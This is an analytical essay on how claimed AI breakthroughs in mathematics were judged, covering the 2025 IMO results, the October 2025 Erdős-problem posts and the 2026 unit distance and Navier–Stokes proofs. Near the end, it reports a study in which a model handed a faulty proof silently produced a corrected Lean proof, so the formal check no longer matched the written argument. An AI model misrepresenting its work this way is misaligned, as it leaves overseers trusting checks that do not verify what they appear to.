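How much the solution to problem 3 should have changed his view of LLMs depends on why he thought it unlikely. Only two of the 25 third problems from 2000 to 2024 have a rating as low as 25, so the chance of an easy one was about 8%. If he thought that an LLM would solve an easy problem 3 half the time and a harder one almost never, the overall chance would be about 4%, close to the 5% he stated. In that case, he was surprised mainly by how easy the problem was, rather than by the models. If he had thought that even an easy problem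 3 was beyond LLMs, he should have revised his view of them considerably. He gave no breakdown, but he had written that some medium problems were within reach of Deep Think, which favours the first reading.

His August article mentions neither the 5% nor the "leap forward". He had been more open on the day of OpenAI's announcement, when he wrote on X that he had not expected LLMs to improve at proofs so soon. He also pointed out that over 15% of students had solved problem 3, more than in any of the previous ten years, but said he was "pretty happy" with how his predictions were holding up. In the article, he moved the goalposts by replacing one standard with another without saying so, even though he had a good reason for the change. He could have avoided this by quoting his old sentence and explaining why it no longer applied.

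Burnham also overstated the case a little in the August article, writing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Burnham's reasons were that in May Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro could sometimes solve problem 3. But no public model in MathArena's test solved problem 1, the easiest for people. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* combines Chen's ratings with another set and puts three of the 2025 problems at 7, two at 8 and one at 9. Public models did not yet solve every problem rated 6 or 7, so at least one of the five, and probably two, was harder than the problems those models were starting to solve reliably.

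Burnham conceded that the models had been reliable, and this may matter more than he allowed. He noted that each model had a single submission and made no logical mistakes in five proofs. A model that solves each of five problems two thirds of the time gets all five right only about 13% of the time. To have an even chance of getting all five right, it needs to solve each one about 87% of the time. He thought this reliability could matter well beyond mathematics, in any field where experts can recognize a good answer but a computer can't check it.

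### The discounts from Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the most careful skeptical analysis that week, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They called the performance "awfully impressive" and acknowledged significant progress. Both models had easily outscored the public models, the best of which had averaged 13 points. They wrote that Deep Think, unlike Google's 2024 system, had worked under the same conditions as the students.

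They first objected that a tie for 27th place in a contest for high-school students was not a historic event. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the models had overtaken the best young mathematicians, but it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving. The rank also depended almost entirely on problem 6. Only six students solved it, and a student who solved the other five problems and earned a single point on problem 6 finished ahead of both models. Anyone who relied on the rank would need a new argument if the next year's models solved the hard problem.

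Marcus and Davis made a better point about secrecy. Neither company had published a technical description of its system. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques, while Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions and added general tips on olympiad problems to its instructions. Marcus and Davis concluded that there was little reason to assume the methods would work on other kinds of problem. They were questioning only the claim of generality, which OpenAI had asked people to accept without evidence, and not the score.

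Marcus and Davis also suspected that OpenAI's system was not a standard LLM because its proofs were clipped and full of self-reassurance, unlike normal chatbot prose. This is weak evidence, since Epoch AI thought the text looked more like a model's raw reasoning than a final answer, and OpenAI may simply not have trained the model to tidy it up. More usefully, Marcus and Davis noted that Deep Think gave a classical geometric proof for problem 2, whereas OpenAI's model turned the problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. This difference is lost in Burnham's table, which lists both models as having ground through the problem.

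They mostly asked questions about cost. They assumed that the computing cost per problem was high but didn't know the figure. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, citing the news agency AFP, reports that the IMO could not confirm how much computing power the models had used or whether people had supervised them. As with o3, a high cost would be a stronger objection to everyday use than to the result. Burnham had said before the contest that he didn't much care if a system needed extra time, because engineers can usually speed things up later.

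Finally, Marcus and Davis questioned whether success at the IMO would carry over to research. They noted that many top mathematicians did well in such contests but many others did not, and that contest skills are far from the most important ones in research. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made the same point from experience, saying that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. A contest result alone can't settle whether an AI could do research. Marcus and Davis went further and called a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". That judgment needs to be checked against later research results.

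Marcus was less careful in a short post on X. He wrote that OpenAI's new model had scored only slightly better than DeepMind's system of the year before, that nobody had seen direct evidence that it was more general, and that it could "barely speak English". It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but comparing 35 points with 28 on a different exam leaves out that DeepMind's system needed the problems translated by hand and took extra days to solve them. His article with Davis explains both, but someone who read only the post would think he had conceded almost nothing.

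### Tao and Litt

The mathematician Terence Tao explained the problem of undisclosed methods by imagining changes to the students' contest. The team leader might give the students several days, rewrite the questions, allow computers, let all six students work together, or offer hints. The leader might also submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if it did badly. Students who might miss a bronze under the normal rules could then win gold. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported AI results unless the laboratory had disclosed its method before the competition.

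Some of these changes don't apply if the companies' accounts are true. OpenAI said its model worked from the official wording without tools, internet access or extra time. But it didn't say how many attempts the model made or how it chose among them. Google said it had used parallel reasoning and general tips. These details matter a lot when comparing a model with a single student, but less when asking whether an AI system can solve the problems at all.

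The concern about silent withdrawal is harder to dismiss. If laboratories announce only their successes, outsiders can't tell how many systems failed, so a published success is weaker evidence than it looks. Burnham had raised the same concern about Google in a note to his forecast. Marcus and Davis read Tao's statement as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's accomplishment, but Tao added that his comments were not specific to any single result.

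Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more willing to judge the result. He called an AI tool that wins IMO gold "obviously immensely impressive" but said it obviously did not mean mathematics was solved. Contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years, and one of his recent papers answered a question he had been thinking about since 2017. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but thought it fairly likely that many or all of them would be overcome during his career.

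Litt also objected when someone discounted the result too heavily. When told that anybody with a decent university education could solve most IMO problems, he called this nonsense, because the vast majority of strong mathematics students can't solve five out of six. He also asked whether the models had submitted wrong answers to problem 6, since a research assistant that can recognize its failures is much more useful. Wei replied that OpenAI's model had recognized that it lacked a correct solution. That was encouraging if true, but outsiders could not check it.

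### The moon-landing comparison

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the result "may end up looking like a “moon‑landing moment” for AI". Marcus and Davis called this preposterous. The comparison is hard to judge because Bubeck said only "may" and didn't say what would show he was wrong. In the same post, he made the more testable claim that a next-word prediction machine had produced "genuinely creative proofs" for hard, novel problems.

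The problems were new and the proofs were correct, but calling the proofs creative was an overclaim, at least on this evidence. Burnham had hoped to find creativity, but after reading the proofs he concluded that none of the five problems required anything existing models had not already shown. Chen was "generally impressed" by how far language models had come in a year, but he found the first five problems surprisingly accessible and thought comparing medals between people and machines was more distracting than helpful.

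Elon Musk made a different mistake when he called the achievement borderline trivial for AI. His company's Grok 4 had scored 11.9% when MathArena tested it on the same problems. OpenAI's staff had more reason to be excited, because they knew how their model worked. Brown said the model was not built for the IMO and that its new techniques helped with answers that are hard to verify. If he was right, those techniques mattered more than the medal, but readers could not examine them.

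### What later evidence tested

The first outside check came almost immediately, in a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang that Marcus and Davis found just before publishing their article. Huang and Yang had got Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already available to the public, to solve the same five problems by using a scaffold that took it through several steps and prompts. Marcus and Davis added the report to their article, noting that two of the solutions had needed problem-specific hints. Burnham also cited the report, but cautioned that nobody had preregistered the experiment or independently verified it.

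If the report is right, it weakens a claim on each side. A general model could get most of the way to gold without secret new training, which counts against the suspicion that gold required an exotic system. OpenAI's claim of a breakthrough also becomes less convincing, because a good harness and more computing time may have been nearly enough. The hints make both conclusions less certain, because Huang and Yang worked after the contest, when solutions were available, and even a small hint from someone who knows the solution can steer a model towards it.

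The models released that summer showed that the public could not yet buy what the companies had advertised, but they settled less than people had hoped because they didn't test the systems that had won gold. By 7 August anyone willing to pay could use a version of Deep Think, but not the one that had won gold. Burnham gave it an older olympiad problem that he thought required something like creativity, and it failed all six times. OpenAI had said that it would not release a model with gold-level ability for many months. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, solved each problem rated 6 or 7 at least once in four tries, but the model was still unreliable on problems that it could sometimes solve.

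The 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, was a better test of the argument about rank. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores. According to GMA Network, only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. A perfect score ties for first place, so the objection that many students did better no longer applies.

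The 2026 exam was also probably more informative than the 2025 one. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives a gold cut-off of 29, six points lower than the year before. The British team tied for eighth, yet only one of its six students solved problem 3, and only that student solved problem 6. A perfect score in 2026 is stronger evidence than 35 points in 2025, because the exam probably includes a problem or two from the gap that Burnham complained about. Someone would still have to read the solutions to find out whether they were creative.

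It is less clear which of these scores the organizers have confirmed. The IMO's president confirmed Google's 2025 score of 35 points but not OpenAI's. The perfect scores of 2026 come from the companies' own announcements. Xiaohongshu says the organizers graded its answers and calls its score the first perfect one by an LLM under the official judging process. Anyone who quotes that score should name the company as the source unless the IMO confirms it.

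Xiaohongshu's account of the rules answers part of Tao's complaint. Under those rules, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time, and could not allow human intervention during the test. Litt's caution still applies even if all these scores are right, because the IMO sets only problems that already have a solution and that at least a few students should be able to solve in an afternoon.

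## Verify a claimed breakthrough: the Erdős problems in October 2025

Unlike olympiad problems, Erdős problems are not guaranteed to have a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them, and some of the employees soon deleted their posts. The mistake arose when one person slightly reworded another's claim, so it helps to read the posts in order.

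### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website one evening and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be unsolved. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Sawhney would once have searched Google for a solution, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which found a published one. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI announced the find on X on 11 October. In the post, quoted in eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had solved the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago", putting the first "solved" in quotation marks himself.

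Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. On 17 October, Sellke wrote that they had used thousands of GPT-5 queries and "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". He listed the ten problem numbers and said GPT-5 had also found significant partial progress on eleven other problems. "Found solutions" can mean solving the problems or locating existing solutions. An earlier post in the thread made clear that he meant locating existing solutions, but someone who saw only his post could easily miss this.

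Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* preserves a post by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, in which he wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others. Weil mistook Sellke's description of a website's label for a claim about mathematics. He also left out the two mathematicians and their thousands of queries, as if GPT-5 had worked alone.

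Weil added that all the problems had been "open for decades". This was wrong for problem 1043, which Erdős and two co-authors published in 1958 and Christian Pommerenke had answered by 1961.

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references that Bloom "personally was unaware of". The Decoder changed "misrepresentation" to "misinterpretation", which is milder because it suggests an honest misreading. Demis Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Both men worked for OpenAI's competitors, but Bloom had no such conflict of interest and had already explained the facts.

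Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. This is believable, since Sellke's sentence is easy to misread on its own, but the two worked for the same company, so Weil could have asked him first.

Bubeck had also posted about the ten solutions that Friday. The Decoder objects that he used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Marcus writes in *Erdosgate* that Bubeck deleted the post the next day, claiming people had misunderstood him, and Marcus says he knows nobody who believes this. On 11 October, six days before the deleted post, Bubeck had posted that the first solution was 20 years old. This is evidence in his favour, because he would hardly have said so if he planned to pass off old proofs as new. But it also shows that he had less excuse than Weil for the loose wording. In a longer post the following week, he admitted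 causing "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and said he was excited about navigating existing knowledge, not about AIs discovering results on their own.

### What GPT-5 had done

A month later, Sawhney and Sellke described their method in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). For every problem that the website listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution, or at least partial progress, despite the label. They ran many of the queries automatically, used GPT-5 to filter the answers, and then checked the references by hand. They found no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

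Problem 339 shows why such a search is useful. It concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members. The squares are an example with r = 4, because every positive whole number is the sum of at most four squares. The question is whether the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all numbers. The problem appeared in 1980 in a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. A person might have to look through hundreds of later papers to find the answer, but GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query.

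The solution to Problem 515 was harder to find because the paper containing it uses different terms. An entire function, such as e^z, is given by a power series that converges everywhere in the complex plane. In 1961 Erdős asked whether every entire function f that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f(z)|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper deals with integrals of e^(−F), where F is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. (Bubeck and colleagues state this inequality backwards, but their argument still holds.) If f is entire, λ log|f| is subharmonic, and substituting it for F turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the integrand in Erdős's question.

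The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so an ordinary search for either would probably miss it. Its result applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows points where the function goes to minus infinity, because log|f| does so wherever f is zero. GPT-5 directed Sawhney and Sellke to passages showing that the definition allows such points.

Pommerenke's answer to problem 1043 is easy to overlook. The problem concerns a polynomial whose leading coefficient is 1, and the region of the complex plane where its absolute value is at most 1. The question is whether this region must cast a shadow of length 2 or less on some line. Pommerenke had an example whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, so the answer is no. But he mentioned it only in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained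 the proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

GPT-5 also contributed a small step on problem 750, one of those with partial progress. The problem asks for an infinite graph with certain properties in which every set of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no lines between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 paper about a slightly different property, that (1 − ε)m of the points can be split into two groups with no lines inside either group. It then noted that the larger group must contain at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is enough. Bubeck and colleagues call the step easy, but a search engine wouldn't have supplied it.

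Another of these problems, 827, asks how many points in the plane are needed to guarantee that k of them can be chosen so that every three lie on a circle of a different radius. Erdős published a flawed argument about it, and Sellke's post credits the mathematicians Martínez and Roldán-Pensado with explaining the mistake and fixing the argument. GPT-5 found their paper, so saying that it caught Erdős's error would repeat Weil's mistake on a smaller scale.

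The count of partial results also fell from eleven to ten in the November paper, which describes the eleventh, problem 1041, as a misprint that the authors had corrected. For one of the ten "solved" problems, number 883, only the second part was solved, as Sellke had already said in his post.

According to The Decoder, Terence Tao saw only "isolated examples of progress" on hard questions but thought AI would be most immediately useful for saving mathematicians time on tedious tasks such as literature search. Sawhney had lost time to a missed paper as a graduate student, when he worked on problem 490 and recommended it to others before finding that someone had solved it in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

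Results over the next few months supported Tao's view. By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through literature search, according to a tally Howlett cites from a page Tao started.

### Did GPT-5 merely copy the answers?

Many commentators went further than Bloom. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, wrote that all ChatGPT seemed to have done was "copy someone else's homework". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

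They were right that the proofs belonged to other people. But GPT-5 gave Sawhney and Sellke references to the papers, and it was Weil, not GPT-5, who falsely claimed that the ten solutions were original. "Copying" also poorly describes finding a proof that leading mathematicians had overlooked in a paper with a different vocabulary. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that it was a mistake to call these models just a search engine, because one had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

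OpenAI's side exaggerated too. Bubeck and colleagues write that GPT-5 had to "apply a genuine understanding of mathematics" to find the papers, but their results don't show this. For instance, they report that GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions, on page 27, the connection between problem 515 and the 1984 paper. The connection was already in print, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data. A test of understanding would need cases where nobody had written the connection down.

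Olson also took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". This doesn't follow from Weil's mistake. By Bayes' rule, the mistake is evidence of slow AI progress only if an executive is more likely to misread a colleague's post when progress is slow than when it is fast, and there is little reason to think so. The mistake is better evidence that OpenAI's managers checked a claim carelessly before posting it. A critic could argue that OpenAI would have announced original solutions if GPT-5 had produced ten of them, so the episode was weak evidence that GPT-5 couldn't yet do this. But that conclusion is about one model in one month, and it would have been almost as reasonable before Weil posted anything.

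Mein-MMO's *AI seemed to have found “solutions for ten previously unsolved problems”* claimed that large language models could not yet solve such a problem independently. The October exercise could not test this claim, because Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to find published solutions, not devise new ones. Less than three months later, an AI system solved a different Erdős problem that had no known earlier solution.

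Marcus made a better criticism when he asked why so many people had believed an extraordinary claim without checking it. They could have checked it quickly, since Sellke had posted the problem numbers and Bloom's website explains its labels.

### How to check a claimed solution

The status label is the first thing to check, since on Bloom's website it reflects only what he has found. The label was often wrong even before October 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some only because people had rediscovered or verified an old proof. The website's wording of the problem is also worth checking, as the misprint in problem 1041 shows.

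Next, someone has to search the literature, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed searches on the website, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. But a search can still miss one. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an AI enthusiast, announced that a language model had solved problem 333 on its own, to the best of his knowledge for the first time. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper.

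Problem 333 must have been on the website's open list in October, when Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 every open problem, so their search apparently missed it. Barreto admitted his mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

A published proof is usually easier to check than a new one, because other mathematicians have had years to find errors. With a new proof, the reader should find out who has read it. Bloom has seen people use AI to produce hundreds of pages that they can't understand. "It could be right. It could be nonsense", he told Science News in *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but the check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant or whether somebody proved it decades ago.

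The website still listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so the ten solutions came from about 700 problems, or roughly one in 70. For a literature search, the number of problems tried hardly affects the value of the ten references, since each is either right or wrong, but it does affect what they show about the method. Nobody knows how many of the 700 problems had a published solution, so nobody can say what share of those solutions GPT-5 found.

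Unreported failures matter more for original proofs, as they do for olympiad results. Science News points out that OpenAI doesn't share every case where its internal model failed or gave a wrong proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* makes a similar complaint about AI companies in general. Epoch AI tries to do better by publishing its list of 68 problems and the code it uses to test models on them.

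Finally, one needs to know what material the model had access to. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 access to the internet, so its solutions would naturally be ones already there. Even without internet access, a model's training data may contain the solution. To rule this out, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares the date when a model's training data ends with the date when someone first solved the problem. This works for recent solutions but not for forgotten ones, because a 1961 paper predates every model's training. A literature search is still necessary.

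The table applies these checks to the two posts.

| Check | Sellke's post | Weil's post |
|---|---|---|
| Status label | Says "listed as open", which is accurate | Says "previously unsolved", which is false |
| Literature search | Describes the results of one, though only the thread makes this plain | Presents the results as new solutions |
| Proof checked | Doesn't say, but gives problem numbers that lead to the references | Doesn't say |
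| Problems tried | Gives "thousands" of queries but no number of problems | Gives neither |
| What the model saw | Clear only from the thread | Doesn't say |

Sellke's post was accurate but incomplete. Adding "published" before "solutions" would have prevented most of the confusion. Weil's post failed the first check. A reader who looked up what "open" meant on Bloom's website would have had good reason to doubt it, even without knowing any mathematics.

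Tao described an AI solution much better in January 2026, when he wrote about problem 728. He said AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. As far as he knew, nobody had published the result before, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. He also warned that for most earlier problems AI had resolved with existing methods, someone later found a solution in the literature.

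## Return to old verdicts when new results arrive: AI mathematics in 2026

After his mistaken claim about problem 333 at Christmas, Kevin Barreto kept working on Erdős problems with his friend Liam Price. Both were in their early twenties and had met on a Discord server about AI, according to Quanta Magazine. They gave GPT-5.2 open problems in batches. They found that it made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make each problem sound easier than it was.

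By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had given them a solution to problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto formally checked the solution with Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

Price asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy check the answer, and repeats this until the solution seems to work. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. In May the two co-authored a paper with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others that resolved problem 1196. The problem concerns sets in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}.

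Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the laboratories. This answers part of the complaint about secrecy after the 2025 olympiad, since anyone willing to pay could try the model that had solved 728.

### How many problems did they try?

The laboratories also worked through Bloom's list. In January, 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind reported that they had used Gemini on 700 conjectures labeled "open". They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. They counted the two groups separately, which Kevin Weil had not done in his post three months earlier.

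In May a separate DeepMind team of 21 reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. This team tried only problems that somebody had already stated in formal logic.

"AI solves nine open Erdős problems" and "AI fails on 344 of 353 Erdős problems" describe the same experiment. The nine successes show that the agent can sometimes do research, but nine in 353 attempts means about a 2.5% chance of solving the next problem, if it resembles the others. If DeepMind's cost figure covers every problem tried, and each cost $300, the whole run cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

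Without formal checks, making many attempts also increases the chance of false claims. Suppose a system writes a proof for each of 700 problems, and human readers wrongly accept one bad proof in a hundred. They would announce about seven false solutions, more than the four real ones DeepMind found in January.

The rise from 0.6% (4 of 700) to 2.5% does not mean that the technology improved fourfold in four months, because the two teams chose their problems differently and may have spent different amounts on each. People also tend to solve the easier problems first, so the ones left on the list get harder. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run avoided the spending problem by fixing the budget, which stops a laboratory from spending more until something works. In that run, AI solved 2 of 68 problems.

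A low success rate doesn't make the solutions trivial, since professional mathematicians also fail on most open problems they try. Given that rate, though, headlines about AI conquering the list seem exaggerated. When Quanta Magazine published its article on the subject, the website listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a much more important Erdős problem, posed in 1946. Given some number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A hundred points in a row, each one unit from the next, give 99 pairs. A 10-by-10 grid with the same spacing gives 180.

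A finer grid gives each point more partners. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point is one unit from those five steps away along its row or column. It is also one unit from those three steps across and four up or down, or vice versa, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside a large grid then has 12 partners instead of 4. Even finer grids, with carefully chosen spacing, increase the number of partners without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More precisely, he thought n points could never have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs one unit apart, for some constant C.

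Most mathematicians believed him, but OpenAI's unreleased model found a counterexample. It used tools from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied those tools to this problem before.

OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed its correctness and importance and presented their own streamlined version. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the work to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He added, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "a really impressive piece of work".

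These reviewers were named, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was leaving academia to work for OpenAI. But readers don't have to rely on their word, because people can rarely build on an argument like this if it is wrong. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and a group of four that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

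OpenAI prepared its next mathematical announcement less carefully. On 1 August it published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on problems that it said had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but the model drew more on existing work than the announcement suggested.

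The cost was also unclear. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as writing that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. That sounds like the total for all ten, but Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving.

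### "Pure fantasy", a year later

These results test a forecast from the previous summer. Shortly after the 2025 olympiad, Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, and they called this "pure fantasy". They paraphrased most of his forecast and said only that he made it before the olympiad, so his year ended by mid-July 2026 at the latest. The unit distance result came in time to count, but the ten August results came too late.

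Whether Schmidt was right depends on what a world-class mathematician does. If producing a proof that a top journal would gladly publish is enough, Gowers's assessment suggests that an AI system did so about two months before the latest possible deadline. If a world-class mathematician must also choose good questions, develop theories and explain them to others, nothing published by July showed that a system could. Schmidt's forecast was too vague to earn him full credit. But "pure fantasy" was wrong on either reading, because the phrase implies practically no chance of happening, and the more modest version happened.

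To support their view, Marcus and Davis wrote that an AI system had proved only one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. (The conjecture says that a certain short list of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false.) That claim covered the years up to 2025, so results from 2026 can't make it false. Their mistake was to treat one success in three decades as a guide to the next twelve months. The old record came largely from older methods, and Marcus and Davis had just reported how far the new systems outscored the public models at the olympiad.

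In the same article, they were more careful about whether the olympiad result would matter for research, and wrote that only time would tell. They added that the tie for 27th place would "not immediately change" the poor record. That was roughly right, since problem 728 came almost six months later and the unit distance result ten months later.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Marcus (2026) called the unit distance result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. That is a fair response to the result, but it doesn't settle what he now thinks of Schmidt's forecast. He would have to repeat the words "pure fantasy" and say whether he still stands by them.

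Sébastien Bubeck's comparison of the olympiad result to a moon landing also needs another look. In September 2026 he called OpenAI's newest result "a spectacular culmination of the arc we have seen over the past twelve months", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. He was right in 2025 to expect much more from AI in mathematics. But if the high point came fourteen months after the olympiad, the olympiad result looks more like an early step than a moon landing.

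The critics of the October 2025 posts were right that Weil's claim was false, and later models' solutions don't change that. But some critics also made predictions, which later results can test. Parmy Olson thought the episode made OpenAI's path to superintelligence look "ever fuzzier", but at least in mathematics, it looked clearer over the following year.

OpenAI seems to have learned something from October, when Weil posted without checking with a colleague. In May, the company brought in nine outside mathematicians before it said anything about the unit distance result. This was also a revision, though an unannounced one. The improvement did not last through the August release.

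### Navier–Stokes: the theorem and the paper

On 8 September OpenAI claimed its biggest result so far. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether it can blow up, meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. The system produced a 166-page proof that a blowup can happen, and a second version in Lean.

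The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The institute's official statement of the problem lists four ways to win the prize, and the two that involve a blowup allow a force. A skeptic might object that the force makes the problem easier, and the version without one was still open. Anyone who now says that only the unforced version counts, though, is changing the standard after seeing the result, unless they said so before September. It is still fair to ask that headlines mention the force.

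OpenAI disclosed more about its attempts than it had in August. After hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, it ran the model on all six that remained, and the model solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked for about 88 hours on the problem it solved and wrote about 130 billion tokens, out of about 300 billion on everything they tried.

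The rumours led to a dispute resembling an argument about contamination. The Pioneer reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been studying similar equations for almost a year and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts. OpenAI said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but at first it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

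Outsiders can't check that investigation. If the drafts had helped, the theorem would still be true, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do without them. The rumours may also have helped, since it is easier to commit 10,000 agents to a problem if you think someone has just solved a similar one.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the theorem, and that the proof would be by far the most important by AI to date if it survived further scrutiny. On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance, so it can't give a formal verdict before late 2028. OpenAI says it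 doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The 166 pages are less secure than the theorem. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. In a simple example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the faulty proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. They asked Astra to write that argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might think that the faulty proof was sound.

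They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one step, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different method. The written and Lean versions also differ in a bound on the effect of pressure and in the argument for that bound.

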